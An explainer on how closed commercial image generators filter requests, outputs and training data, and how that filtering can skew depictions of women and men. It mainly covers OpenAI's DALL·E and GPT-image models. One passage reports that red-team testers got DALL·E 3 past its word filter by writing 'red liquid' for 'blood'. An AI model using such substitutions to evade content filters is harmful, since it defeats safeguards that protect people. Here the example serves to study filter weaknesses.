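# Safety filters and bias safeguards in closed commercial image generators

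## What a closed image generator is and where its safeguards sit

A closed image generator is a service that makes pictures from written descriptions while its maker keeps the model, code and filters private. People use one through an app such as ChatGPT, or through an API, an interface that lets a program send the request. For example, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* how he used one command to send an OpenAI model a chart and an instruction to add a raccoon scientist, and got back the same chart with a raccoon in a lab coat. In September 2026, The Next Web reported OpenAI's own count of more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the API.

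Companies add safeguards to these services mainly to block harmful pictures, such as graphic violence or sexual images of real people, and in some cases to correct demographic bias. This bias is a systematic skew in the people a generator depicts or in how it depicts them, such as drawing nearly every doctor as a man.

Outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs of a closed image generator. With a model such as Stable Diffusion, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, then run it on their own machine, inspect it and remove its filters. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a benchmark of captioned food pictures, tested two public imitations of OpenAI's first DALL·E because the original's weights were unavailable. Results from an imitation may not hold for the original.

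### How the models make a picture

Most current systems use one of two methods, diffusion or autoregressive generation, which *Semantic Context Matters* (2025) describes as the two dominant approaches.

Diffusion became a serious method for images when Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that it could produce high-quality pictures. Training begins by spoiling real ones. The program takes a training image and mixes in random noise:

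noisy image = a × original + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

At the first step, a is close to 1 and the image looks almost unchanged. By the last step (the thousandth, in their experiments), a is close to 0 and nothing recognizable remains. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and predicts the added noise. Training repeats this for many images at randomly chosen steps, each time adjusting the weights to shrink the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

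Generation runs the process backwards:

1. The program fills a canvas with pure random noise.
2. The network predicts which part of the canvas is noise. The program removes a little of it, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. The program repeats this until the last step, when it adds no fresh noise and the canvas holds a finished picture.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that rough shapes appear first and details later. It also describes faster variants that need only one or a few steps. Many systems reduce computation further by denoising a compressed version of the image and expanding it to full size at the end.

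The text steers every step, because the network receives the prompt along with the noisy canvas. A technique called guidance makes the steering stronger. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict noise both with and without a description, by randomly withholding the description during training. At each step of generation they computed both predictions and combined them:

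guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with description − w × prediction without it

A larger guidance weight w pushes the picture further towards features specific to the description. Individual pictures then look better but resemble one another more. Ho and Salimans used category labels, such as the dog breed "malamute", but the same formula works with a sentence. It seems plausible that strong guidance also narrows the range of people who appear for a prompt like "a doctor", though their experiments did not test this.

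An autoregressive image model makes a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text and the pieces before it, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. The first DALL·E worked this way, as Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. They compressed each image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens. Each token is a code for a small patch of the image and can take 8,192 values. Their network read up to 256 text tokens and predicted the 1,024 image tokens in sequence, then a decoder turned the grid into pixels. *SJD++* (2025) lists the same parts as typical of newer models: a tokenizer, a next-token predictor and a decoder. The choice of each token is partly random, because the network outputs probabilities and the program draws from them. *MAR-GRPO* (2026) describes hybrids in which an autoregressive network lays out the image and a small decoder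 related to diffusion renders it.

### The model, the service and the system card

The image model is one component of the service, and a company may surround it with a chat model, filters, a rewriting step, a watermark and rules for accounts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that red teamers, people who probe a system for weaknesses, reached the model through both ChatGPT and the API. It warns that the two routes had different safeguards in some cases and could give different results. A finding about "DALL·E 3" therefore describes the route tested, as it was on that date.

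Chat models and image models are not always clearly separate. When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to its chat model GPT-4o, it described the generator as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT, unlike DALL·E, which was by then a diffusion model. A company can still put separate filters before and after such a model.

Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from system cards, which are developers' published accounts of a system's risks, safeguards and test results. Some companies call them model cards or service cards. OpenAI credits the format to the model cards that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 and the system cards that Meta introduced in 2022.

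The company decides what goes into its system card. OpenAI gave bias its own section in the DALL·E 3 card, with example pictures from before and after its correction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated September 2026, has no section on demographic bias and does not state whether the model uses diffusion. It is therefore unclear from the card whether OpenAI still corrects for bias in that product. Cards also go out of date quickly. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page already listed a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

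### One request, stage by stage

The example below follows the prompt "a portrait of a doctor" after someone types it into a chat app. The route is a composite drawn mainly from the DALL·E 3 and Images 2.5 cards, and other services may skip a stage or change the order.

1. **Chat model.** The user's words go in, along with the earlier conversation. Out comes either a refusal, which the user reads as an ordinary reply, or a request to the image tool. In Images 2.5 a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies at this point. The doctor raises no objection, and the user simply waits.

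2. **Input filter.** The text goes in, together with any picture the user has uploaded, and a decision comes out: allow or block. DALL·E 3 used classifiers, models that sort an input into categories such as allowed and disallowed, and lists of forbidden words. A user whose request passes sees no sign of the check. One whose request fails gets no picture.

3. **Prompt rewriting.** The short request goes in and a longer one comes out. With DALL·E 3, the chat model GPT-4 wrote the prompt that the image model received. It filled in details when the request was vague, removed the names of public figures and gave people specific attributes. "A portrait of a doctor" might become a portrait of a middle-aged Black woman in a white coat, in a sunlit clinic. Unless the app displays the new text, the user cannot tell which details came from the rewriting and which from the image model.

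4. **Image model.** The rewritten prompt and some randomness go in, and a picture comes out. The user does not necessarily see it yet. Running the same prompt again with different randomness gives a different picture, and perhaps a different-looking doctor.

5. **Output filter.** The finished picture goes in, and the filter either releases or withholds it. The check catches what the earlier ones could not foresee, since a harmless prompt can produce a picture that breaks the rules. The portrait passes. Had the filter withheld it, the user would have seen a failed request and might not have known that a picture ever existed.

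6. **Provenance mark.** The approved picture goes in and comes out looking the same, with a record that AI made it. Images 2.5 adds two such marks: metadata in an industry format called C2PA, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The user needs a suitable tool to detect either one. The marks do not affect what the picture shows.

The order of the second and third stages seems to differ between systems. OpenAI describes the DALL·E 3 input classifiers as checking messages between ChatGPT and its users. In Images 2.5, a monitoring model checks everything that enters the image tool, which would include any text the chat model has rewritten. A filter placed before the rewriting checks the user's request, which can differ a good deal from the prompt the image model receives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduces a "thinking mode" in which the system can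 reason about a basic prompt and search the web before it produces the final image.

Some safeguards act outside this path. Developers can remove material from the training data before anyone types a request, and they can review past activity for patterns of misuse after images are delivered. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes such a review for biological risks. It combines automated systems with human reviewers and can lead to suspended accounts.

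### Judging one picture and judging many

The filters at stages two and five check one request or picture at a time against a written policy. A person can check the same item against the same policy to see whether the filter was right. A filter is wrong if it lets through something the policy forbids or blocks something the policy allows. The second error is called over-refusal.

Correcting bias is a different kind of task because the problem may not lie in any single picture. A portrait of a male doctor breaks no rule, but a service that draws doctors as men nearly every time is biased, and blocking the portraits one by one would make no sense. A bias safeguard instead tries to change how often different kinds of people appear across many pictures. DALL·E 3 did this by rewriting prompts. When a request didn't specify a person's gender or race, the rewriting could add these details and vary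 them from one request to the next.

One picture cannot show whether a bias safeguard works. If a balanced service draws men in half of its doctor portraits and a skewed one draws them in 90%, a single male doctor could easily come from either. Four in a row would come from the balanced service about 6% of the time and from the skewed one about 66% of the time, which is suggestive but far from proof. For ten in a row, the figures are roughly 0.1% and 35%, so an observer could rule out the balanced service with high confidence, though only for that one prompt.

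OpenAI's evaluations for DALL·E 3 followed the same division. For sexual imagery, it checked whether its classifier identified individual pictures correctly. For demographic bias, it checked whether the rewriting added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, then measured how often each gender and race appeared across the rewritten prompts. Unlike the content filter, the bias safeguard also requires a decision about what the mix of people should be. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

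The two kinds of safeguard can also interfere with each other. If an output filter withholds harmless portraits of women more often than harmless portraits of men, users will see fewer women than men, even when the image model generates both equally often. Each blocked picture would look like an isolated mistake, and people would notice the skew only by counting the images that passed the filter.

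## Which commercial services are known to use diffusion models

OpenAI has confirmed that DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, but withdrew it in 2026. The generator that became ChatGPT's default in March 2025 is autoregressive, and OpenAI does not specify the architecture of two later versions, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, in their system cards. Google identifies its Gemini image models by the language models they build on, which does not show how they generate images. Audits often use "diffusion model" as a general name for commercial image generators, which is now wrong for some of them.

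The strongest evidence of a model's architecture is the company's own statement in a research paper or system card. A passing remark, for example in a product demonstration or in court, is weaker evidence because the speaker may not have meant it as an exact description. Inferences that outsiders draw from the generated images are weaker still. If there is no such evidence, the architecture counts as undisclosed.

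### OpenAI's models

OpenAI has changed its image generation method at least twice. The first DALL·E, in 2021, was autoregressive, and DALL·E 3, in 2023, used diffusion. The evidence for diffusion is in the DALL·E 3 system card, where OpenAI describes a safeguard that nudges "the diffusion model" towards more appropriate pictures and mentions the "diffusion sampling process".

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) states more directly that DALL·E "operates as a diffusion model", whereas 4o image generation "is an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". Together with the earlier card, this establishes that DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. It is weaker evidence for DALL·E 2, because the statement covers the whole DALL·E series and is wrong about the first model.

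ChatGPT still offered a diffusion model after 4o image generation became the default on 25 March 2025. Users could reach the older model through a separate "DALL·E GPT", a version of ChatGPT set up for that purpose. For well over a year, a picture "made with ChatGPT" could have come from either kind of model, so a study from that period needs to state which one it used.

OpenAI released the next version on 16 December 2025. *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, describes it as a new flagship image model, available to developers as gpt-image-1.5. Because the model is new, it may not use the same architecture as 4o.

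OpenAI seems to have chosen not to disclose how ChatGPT Images 2.0 works in April 2026. The model's card covers filters, safety tests and watermarks but not how the model makes pictures. OpenAI also declined to answer a question about this at a press briefing, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. The Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, describes where the training data came from and how OpenAI filtered them, but it doesn't name an architecture either.

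Spelling in generated images is an uncertain clue to whether a service uses diffusion. Diffusion models used to garble written words. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, the founder of the AI company Lesan, told TechCrunch in 2024 that writing probably covers only a tiny part of an image, so a model learns the patterns that fill more of it. Images 2.0 spells well, which might suggest that it is autoregressive, but a system can combine autoregression with diffusion, and better training might also teach a diffusion model to spell.

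According to the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons by giving them questions from its language-model tests and telling them to draw a picture containing their working and a final answer. It then graded the answer in the picture. This test would make little sense for a generator with no language ability, so a language model probably plays some part in the system. The system could still use diffusion to turn the language model's output into pixels.

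### Hybrids

OpenAI hinted at such a combination when it launched 4o image generation. The first example in *Pagpapakilala ng 4o Image Generation* (2025), the Filipino edition of its launch page, is a generated photograph of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard. The prompt specified the text on the board, which described a design problem and a solution.

The board begins with the idea of modelling text, pixels and sound together in "one big autoregressive transformer". A transformer is the type of network behind most chatbots. Applied to all three as one long sequence, the autoregressive method gives:

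p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here p(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second element given the first. The advantages listed include broad world knowledge and better rendering of text. The drawbacks are that different kinds of data carry information at different rates, and that the amount of computation does not adapt to this. A color picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than 3 million numbers, many of which are easy to guess from their neighbors, as in a clear sky. A model that predicted every number in turn would spend as much computation on a patch of sky as on a face of the same size.

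The solution on the board is to have the transformer predict a compressed version of the picture and have "a powerful decoder" produce the pixels. A small diagram shows tokens entering a transformer, followed by diffusion and then pixels. In such a hybrid, the transformer would turn the prompt into image tokens, which would guide a diffusion decoder in making the full-size picture.

If the decoder sees only the tokens, the two parts combine like this:

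p(tokens, pixels | prompt) = p(tokens | prompt) × p(pixels | tokens)

The transformer supplies the first factor on the right and the diffusion decoder supplies the second.

The text on the board is suggestive evidence that 4o uses a diffusion decoder, but it is only a passing remark. OpenAI wrote it to demonstrate legible handwriting, and the argument starts with "Suppose". Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI states that it trained its models on the joint distribution of online images and text, which matches the board's starting point. However, OpenAI still formally describes 4o as "autoregressive", and a diffusion decoder is plausible but unconfirmed.

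If 4o does have a diffusion decoder, OpenAI could call it autoregressive, an auditor could write that it uses diffusion, and both would be correct. It is more useful to know which part of the model determines which features of the image. For the prompt "a doctor", detailed tokens may already fix whether the doctor is a man or a woman, leaving the decoder to add little beyond skin texture and the weave of the coat. If the tokens are coarser, the decoder might also determine some of the facial features. The finished image does not show which part determined them.

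### Google's models

Google sells its recent image generators under the name Nano Banana. The first dates from August 2025, Nano Banana Pro from November 2025 and Nano Banana 2 from February 2026 (Raisinghani, *Nano Banana 2*, 2026). The model cards mostly call Nano Banana Pro "Gemini 3 Pro Image" and Nano Banana 2 "Gemini 3.1 Flash Image".

The architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers the reader to that model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* use the same formula, naming Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the respective base models. These entries do not establish whether each model generates images by predicting tokens, by diffusion or by both.

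*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes that distinction explicitly. It lists the architecture as a transformer based on Gemini 3 Flash with an "undisclosed rendering model". The rendering model would produce the pixels, as the decoder does in a hybrid.

The same article lists a maximum output of about 4,000 tokens per image for Nano Banana 2 and a maximum image size of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, or nearly 17 million pixels. If those tokens encode the whole image, each one represents roughly 4,000 pixels, a patch of about 64 by 64, and another component would have to fill in much of the detail. That component could be a diffusion decoder, a different kind of decoder, or a separate upscaling tool. The token count might also be just a unit for setting limits and prices.

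Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists a "DiffusionGemma" from June 2026 under Gemma, Google's family of open models. The name suggests that Google has used diffusion within a family better known for language models, so a model's family name also doesn't establish which method it uses.

### Retired models

Several of the models in published studies are no longer available. OpenAI notified developers on 14 November 2025 that it would remove DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from the API on 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* later confirmed the removal. OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that the DALL·E GPT would leave ChatGPT on 30 August, according to Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30. Download your images before then* (2026).

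Other companies also offered DALL·E 3 in their products. TechCrunch, for example, credits an older DALL·E 3 picture to Microsoft Designer. A study of a Microsoft product may therefore have tested an OpenAI model, and other companies may have stopped using DALL·E 3 on different dates than OpenAI did.

OpenAI recommended that developers using DALL·E 3 switch to gpt-image-1 or the smaller gpt-image-1-mini. In its later Images 2.0 card, OpenAI refers to 4o image generation as version 1.0, so gpt-image-1 is presumably the API name for the same generator. If so, developers who followed the advice moved their apps from a diffusion model to an autoregressive one, perhaps without their users knowing. They may soon have had to switch again, because in November 2026 OpenAI listed gpt-image-1-mini and gpt-image-1.5 for shutdown on 1 December and gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027.

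Image models now have short lifespans. OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from the API 31 months after the date of its system card. The planned lifespan of gpt-image-1.5 was just under a year, and that of gpt-image-2 is less than ten months. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model, compared with six months for most generally available models, and reserves the right to act faster over safety or legal concerns. An audit that takes a year from first prompt to publication can easily appear after the model it tested has been retired.

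There are two partial remedies when a model is shut down. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using it after the shutdown date. Successive versions also overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) is dated 4 November, so researchers have about three months to send the same prompts to gpt-image-2 and its replacement.

Google has retired Imagen, its separate family of image generators. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* warned developers that all Imagen models would shut down as early as 17 August 2026 and directed them to the Gemini 3 image models. OpenAI had made a similar change when it replaced DALL·E with a generator built into its chat model, and it documented a move away from diffusion. Google's notice describes a change of products, not of architecture, and the model cards for the Gemini image models do not establish that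 they work without diffusion.

| Model | Architecture | Strength of evidence | Source | Date | Offered by its maker in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Diffusion | In passing, for the DALL·E series as a whole | OpenAI, GPT-4o addendum | March 2025 | No |
| DALL·E 3 | Diffusion | Stated by the company | OpenAI, system card; confirmed in the GPT-4o addendum | October 2023; March 2025 | No |
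| 4o image generation | Autoregressive | Stated by the company | OpenAI, GPT-4o addendum | March 2025 | Replaced in ChatGPT; API status unclear |
| 4o image generation: decoder | Possibly diffusion | In passing, in a demonstration | OpenAI, launch page | March 2025 | As above |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Undisclosed | OpenAI declined to say | OpenAI, system card; TechCrunch | April 2026 | Yes, in the API until February 2027 |
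| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Undisclosed | No statement in the card | OpenAI, system card | September 2026 | Probably, in the API; not on November's shutdown list |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | Based on Gemini 3 Pro; drawing method not given | Only the base model stated | Google DeepMind, model card | November 2025 | Probably |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) | Based on Gemini 3 Flash; drawing method undisclosed | Only the base model stated | Google DeepMind, model card; *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* | February 2026 | Probably |
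| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | Based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite; drawing method not given | Only the base model stated | Google DeepMind, model card | June 2026 | Probably |

These grades do not apply to other models, even from the same company. ChatGPT Images 2.6, Nano Banana 2.1 and Imagen 4 each have their own card. The record on OpenAI and Google also does not establish how Adobe Firefly, Midjourney, ByteDance's Seedream, or the image models of Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta, Black Forest Labs and Stability AI work. Their absence from the table does not mean that these companies keep their methods secret.

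### Which safeguards depend on the architecture

Most of the safeguards around an image model would work with either diffusion or autoregressive generation. A prompt filter runs before the image is generated, and an image filter needs only the finished pixels. OpenAI has placed checks at both stages for DALL·E 3, which used diffusion, for the autoregressive 4o, and for Images 2.0 and 2.5, whose architecture it has not disclosed. It says the safeguards for Images 2.5 rest on the same foundations as those for 2.0, which built on those for 1.5.

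To judge whether an uploaded photograph shows a child, OpenAI built a classifier for 4o from one it already used for Sora, its video generator. Although 4o's image generator is built into the chat model, an input filter can still block a request after the chat model calls the image tool and before the tool makes a picture.

The clearest example of a safeguard that depends on diffusion is one in DALL·E 3 that steered denoising away from sexual imagery. When an output classifier flagged an image, the system ran the prompt again and used a classifier to influence the diffusion process. This method needs a partly denoised image to adjust, which a purely autoregressive model doesn't produce. After it stopped using diffusion, OpenAI could still use a classifier to check finished images, but it would have needed a new way to steer generation. The safeguards OpenAI lists for 4o are refusals by the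 chat model, blocking before and after generation, and extra protection for minors.

In a hybrid, a developer could still steer the diffusion decoder, but the effect would depend on the tokens. If they already represented a naked figure, the decoder might be able to change little more than the details, and it would make more sense to intervene while the transformer was generating the tokens.

Safeguards that work through training depend less on how a model generates images. A developer can remove harmful pictures from the training data of either kind of model, or add more varied portraits. But this only affects the model trained on that data, so the developer has to repeat or at least recheck the work for each new model. A text filter, by contrast, can often stay in place when the model changes.

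Architecture can also affect what the filters have to catch. OpenAI says 4o's "fundamental difference" from DALL·E gives it several new abilities, including transforming uploaded pictures, producing photorealistic images and following detailed instructions. The company warned that, without safeguards, people could alter photographs in ways that harm those depicted. A check on uploads therefore matters more for 4o than for DALL·E, although the same check would work just as well with a diffusion model.

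None of this shows that either method is safer or less biased. OpenAI found less demographic bias in 4o than in DALL·E 3, but the two differ in much more than architecture. DALL·E 3 received prompts written by a separate chat model, while 4o is part of the chat model and can use its knowledge. To isolate the effect of diffusion, researchers would need two models that had the same training data and safeguards and differed only in how they generated images.

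## How training data is filtered, and how filtering can create bias

The earliest safeguard is the removal of unwanted images from the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that the company deleted about 5% of a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. Most of the deleted images were harmless. OpenAI also noticed that models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the unfiltered data. It largely corrected this by giving some of the remaining images extra weight in training. Companies publish much less about their current models, and nothing that shows whether their filters still have this effect.

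### From a category to a deletion

OpenAI built filters for two categories, graphic violence and sexual content. The process had five steps:

1. The developer writes a specification of the category. It has to settle cases such as a Renaissance nude or a photograph of surgery.
2. People label example images as inside or outside the category. OpenAI began with a few hundred of each.
3. The developer trains a classifier on these labels. For any new image it outputs a score, which is higher the more the image resembles the unwanted examples.
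4. The developer chooses a threshold, the score above which an image has to go.
5. A program scores the whole collection and deletes every image above the threshold.

A few hundred examples don't cover the variety in hundreds of millions of images, so OpenAI searched for more. It set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly every unwanted image it could recognize, along with many harmless ones, and people labeled the results. The classifier learned from these labels not to flag harmless images, but this method couldn't find unwanted images that scored low. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labeled data and noted which unwanted images they tended to miss. People then labeled the images in the main collection that looked most like the missed ones.

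The choice of threshold trades one kind of error for another. Here is an invented collection of 10,000 images, of which 100 are sexual:

| Threshold | Images deleted | Sexual images among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 55 | 55% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 500 | 98 | 98% | 20% |

Recall is the share of unwanted images that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the category. OpenAI favored recall, reasoning that it could always teach a model something new with more data later, whereas removing something a model had already learned is much harder. As a result, the deleted 5% included a large number of harmless pictures.

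Hash-matching can identify known illegal images without this kind of judgment. A program computes a fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model that outputs text, lists hash-matching among the methods the company may use.

### Why the filter removed more women than men

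To test its filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, as OpenAI had intended. However, when given the harmless prompt "a ceo", it drew men almost exclusively, while the unfiltered version drew more men than women.

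OpenAI suggested two causes. The original collection may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would delete more pictures of women. The classifier may also have been biased, for instance by flagging harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. A better classifier would fix only the second problem.

OpenAI checked this on a large scale using the captions and found that filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Word counts are only a proxy for who appears in the pictures, but the larger drop for "woman" is consistent with the GLIDE test.

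The gap seems too small to explain the "ceo" result by itself. Suppose that 20% of the original CEO pictures showed women, and that the filter deleted 14% of those and 6% of the pictures of men. The share of women would fall only to 18.6%. Perhaps the filter removed a larger share of pictures of businesswomen than of women in general, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance, which strong guidance could make worse. It is hard to tell because OpenAI published no counts for this prompt.

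### Restoring the balance

In an invented example, a collection has 1,000 images, 500 of women and 500 of men. A filter removes 20% of the images of women and 5% of the images of men, leaving 400 of women and 475 of men. Images of women now make up 400 of the remaining 875, or 45.7%.

The developer can restore the balance by making each remaining image count for more:

weight for images of women = 500 / 400 = 1.25

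weight for images of men = 500 / 475 ≈ 1.05

In training, each image's weight multiplies the model's error on that image. An error on a picture of a woman therefore counts 1.25 times, and the 400 pictures have the same total influence as the original 500.

Real collections rarely have a reliable gender label on every image, and a filter can skew many things besides gender. OpenAI therefore calculated weights without choosing the groups by hand. It drew equal numbers of images from the full and filtered collections and trained a new classifier to guess which collection each image came from. The weight was then:

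weight = P(full | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the full collection, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the invented example, a classifier that could detect only gender would give pictures of women a weight of about 1.09 and pictures of men about 0.92. Each group would then have a total weight of 437.5, so the balance would again be even. The balance depends only on the ratio between the weights.

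This classifier has to be fairly crude. One that reproduced the filter's decisions exactly would give all 875 remaining images the same weight, because each is equally over-represented in the filtered collection, and the share of women would stay at 45.7%. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, so that it would pick up broad kinds of images without learning the filter itself.

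The method worked well by OpenAI's measures. After further training with the weights, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. In the weighted captions, "woman" and "man" both returned to within 1% of their original frequencies.

Reweighting can only restore the original mix of images. The unfiltered GLIDE model already generated more male than female CEOs, and OpenAI said fixing biases in the original data was beyond the scope of the work. Reweighting also can't restore lost variety. If a filter deletes nearly every picture of a woman swimming, giving more weight to pictures of women in offices restores women's overall share of the training data but teaches the model little about women swimming.

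OpenAI changed the filters themselves for DALL·E 3 in 2023. It reported that women were over-represented among the images its filters had removed as sexual. It loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for subcategories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. OpenAI said it had "lowered the threshold" for the broad filters. In the scoring scheme above, a lower threshold would delete more images, but this change enlarged the training set.

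Loosening a filter keeps more real images in the training data, whereas reweighting only compensates for their removal. If the invented filter were loosened to remove 8% of the images of women and 3% of those of men, 460 images of women and 485 of men would remain, and women would make up 48.7% without reweighting. The drawback is that more borderline material reaches the model. OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures for the change, so its size is unknown. By default, the people in DALL·E 3's images tended to look white, female and young, so the filter was not the only influence on who appeared. Women could also be overrepresented overall but underrepresented for particular prompts, such as "a ceo".

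Removing duplicates may shrink a collection more than safety filters do. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of the DALL·E 2 training data as near-duplicates, to stop the model from reproducing training images. It did not report measuring how this affected the mix of people in the data.

### What companies now say about their training data

Much of the current information exists because of new laws. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the standard form, which has a field for the removal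 of illegal content but none for a filter's threshold or its effect on different groups.

The table below compares the Images 2.5 card with Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

| Company and model | Stated sources | Stated safety filtering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Public internet, third parties, users, human trainers and researchers | Safety classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content |
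| Google, Imagen 4 (now retired) | "A large dataset" of images, text and annotations | Removal of unsafe and violent images; filters for unsafe captions |
| Adobe, Firefly Image Model 5 | Licensed collections, open datasets, public-domain images, other private datasets, synthetic images | Classifiers for child sexual abuse material; classifiers and human moderators for other harmful content |
| Midjourney, V8 to V8.2 | Web crawling, public datasets, licensed and purchased data, user prompts, synthetic images | Removal of "certain data" with a known risk of child sexual abuse material, and of other disallowed content |

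Adobe's claim to train on licensed material fits most of the sources it lists. It holds commercial licenses, and it reports searching sites such as Flickr for public-domain pictures rather than crawling the web. But it also used unnamed private datasets and synthetic images, some of them from Firefly. Licenses only cover the right to use pictures, so even a fully licensed stock library could be biased, for example if most of the executives it shows are men.

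Companies also differ on whether to train on AI-generated images. Google removed them from Imagen 4's training data because they can carry artifacts or biases, while Adobe and Midjourney train on some. Neither Adobe nor Midjourney reports whether this changes the mix of people in their models' images.

Midjourney's disclosures suggest that legal duties increase transparency, but only up to a point. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires data. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure under California law, then listed its main types of data source in January. Its EU summary followed in March, but where the form required Midjourney to name the most relevant domains it crawled, the company wrote ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites".

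There is even less information about Amazon and xAI. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that has found 80 EU summaries, lists other models from both companies but no image generator from either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranked xAI and Midjourney joint last among 13 companies, with 14 points out of 100 each, and gave Amazon no points for basic information about its models. These scores measure general openness and don't show how either company filters images.

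The tracker also lists 46 models for which no summary was found, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana. It grades the documents that were found from A+ to F, based on how informative they are, not how well the filters work. For transparency, Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 both received C+ and Midjourney received D. For usefulness, Firefly received B+ and the other two received D+.

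Companies are vague partly by choice. Adobe and Midjourney report "more than 1 billion images", the top range on the EU form, whereas Getty Images' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* gives a count of 479 million for its generator. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives one general description for all the company's systems and refers readers to the system cards for more. The Images 2.5 card has one paragraph on training data.

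None of these documents would let an outsider check a filter. They omit the full specification of each category, the threshold, the number of images removed, the error rates, the effect on different groups, and whether the company reweighted the remaining images. Outsiders also can't identify the filter's effect from a service's images alone. If a generator produces too few images of women, the cause might be the original data, the filter or a later stage. OpenAI could isolate the filter's effect by training the same model on filtered and unfiltered data, but outsiders can't do this with a closed generator.

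### Why a model can still draw a category that its maker removed

Filters miss some images. At the rates in the earlier example, a filter with 98% recall would leave 60,000 sexual images in a collection of 300 million.

Even a perfect filter on training data would not be enough to prevent forbidden images, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained without pictures of wounds may still be able to depict red paint, torn clothing and people lying on the ground. Testers found that DALL·E 3 would accept "red liquid" in place of "blood". OpenAI presented this as a weakness of filters that check the user's words, but it also shows how a harmless description can lead to a forbidden picture. A model could likewise produce nudity after learning the shape of the body from swimwear, sculpture and anatomical drawings.

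Early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content, including nudity in medical scenes, after OpenAI had filtered the training data. OpenAI had aimed to remove only the most explicit material, so the model may have learned to produce such content from the milder pictures that remained, rather than by combining concepts from other images.

The limits of data filtering are clearer for fake pictures of real people. A company would have little reason to remove pictures of a politician or a prison cell from its training data, since both are ordinary subjects, but a model trained on both can generate a picture of the politician in a cell. If the service accepts uploads, a user can supply the face even if the training data included no pictures of that person. Only a check on the request or the finished picture can catch these fakes.

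## How requests and finished images are screened

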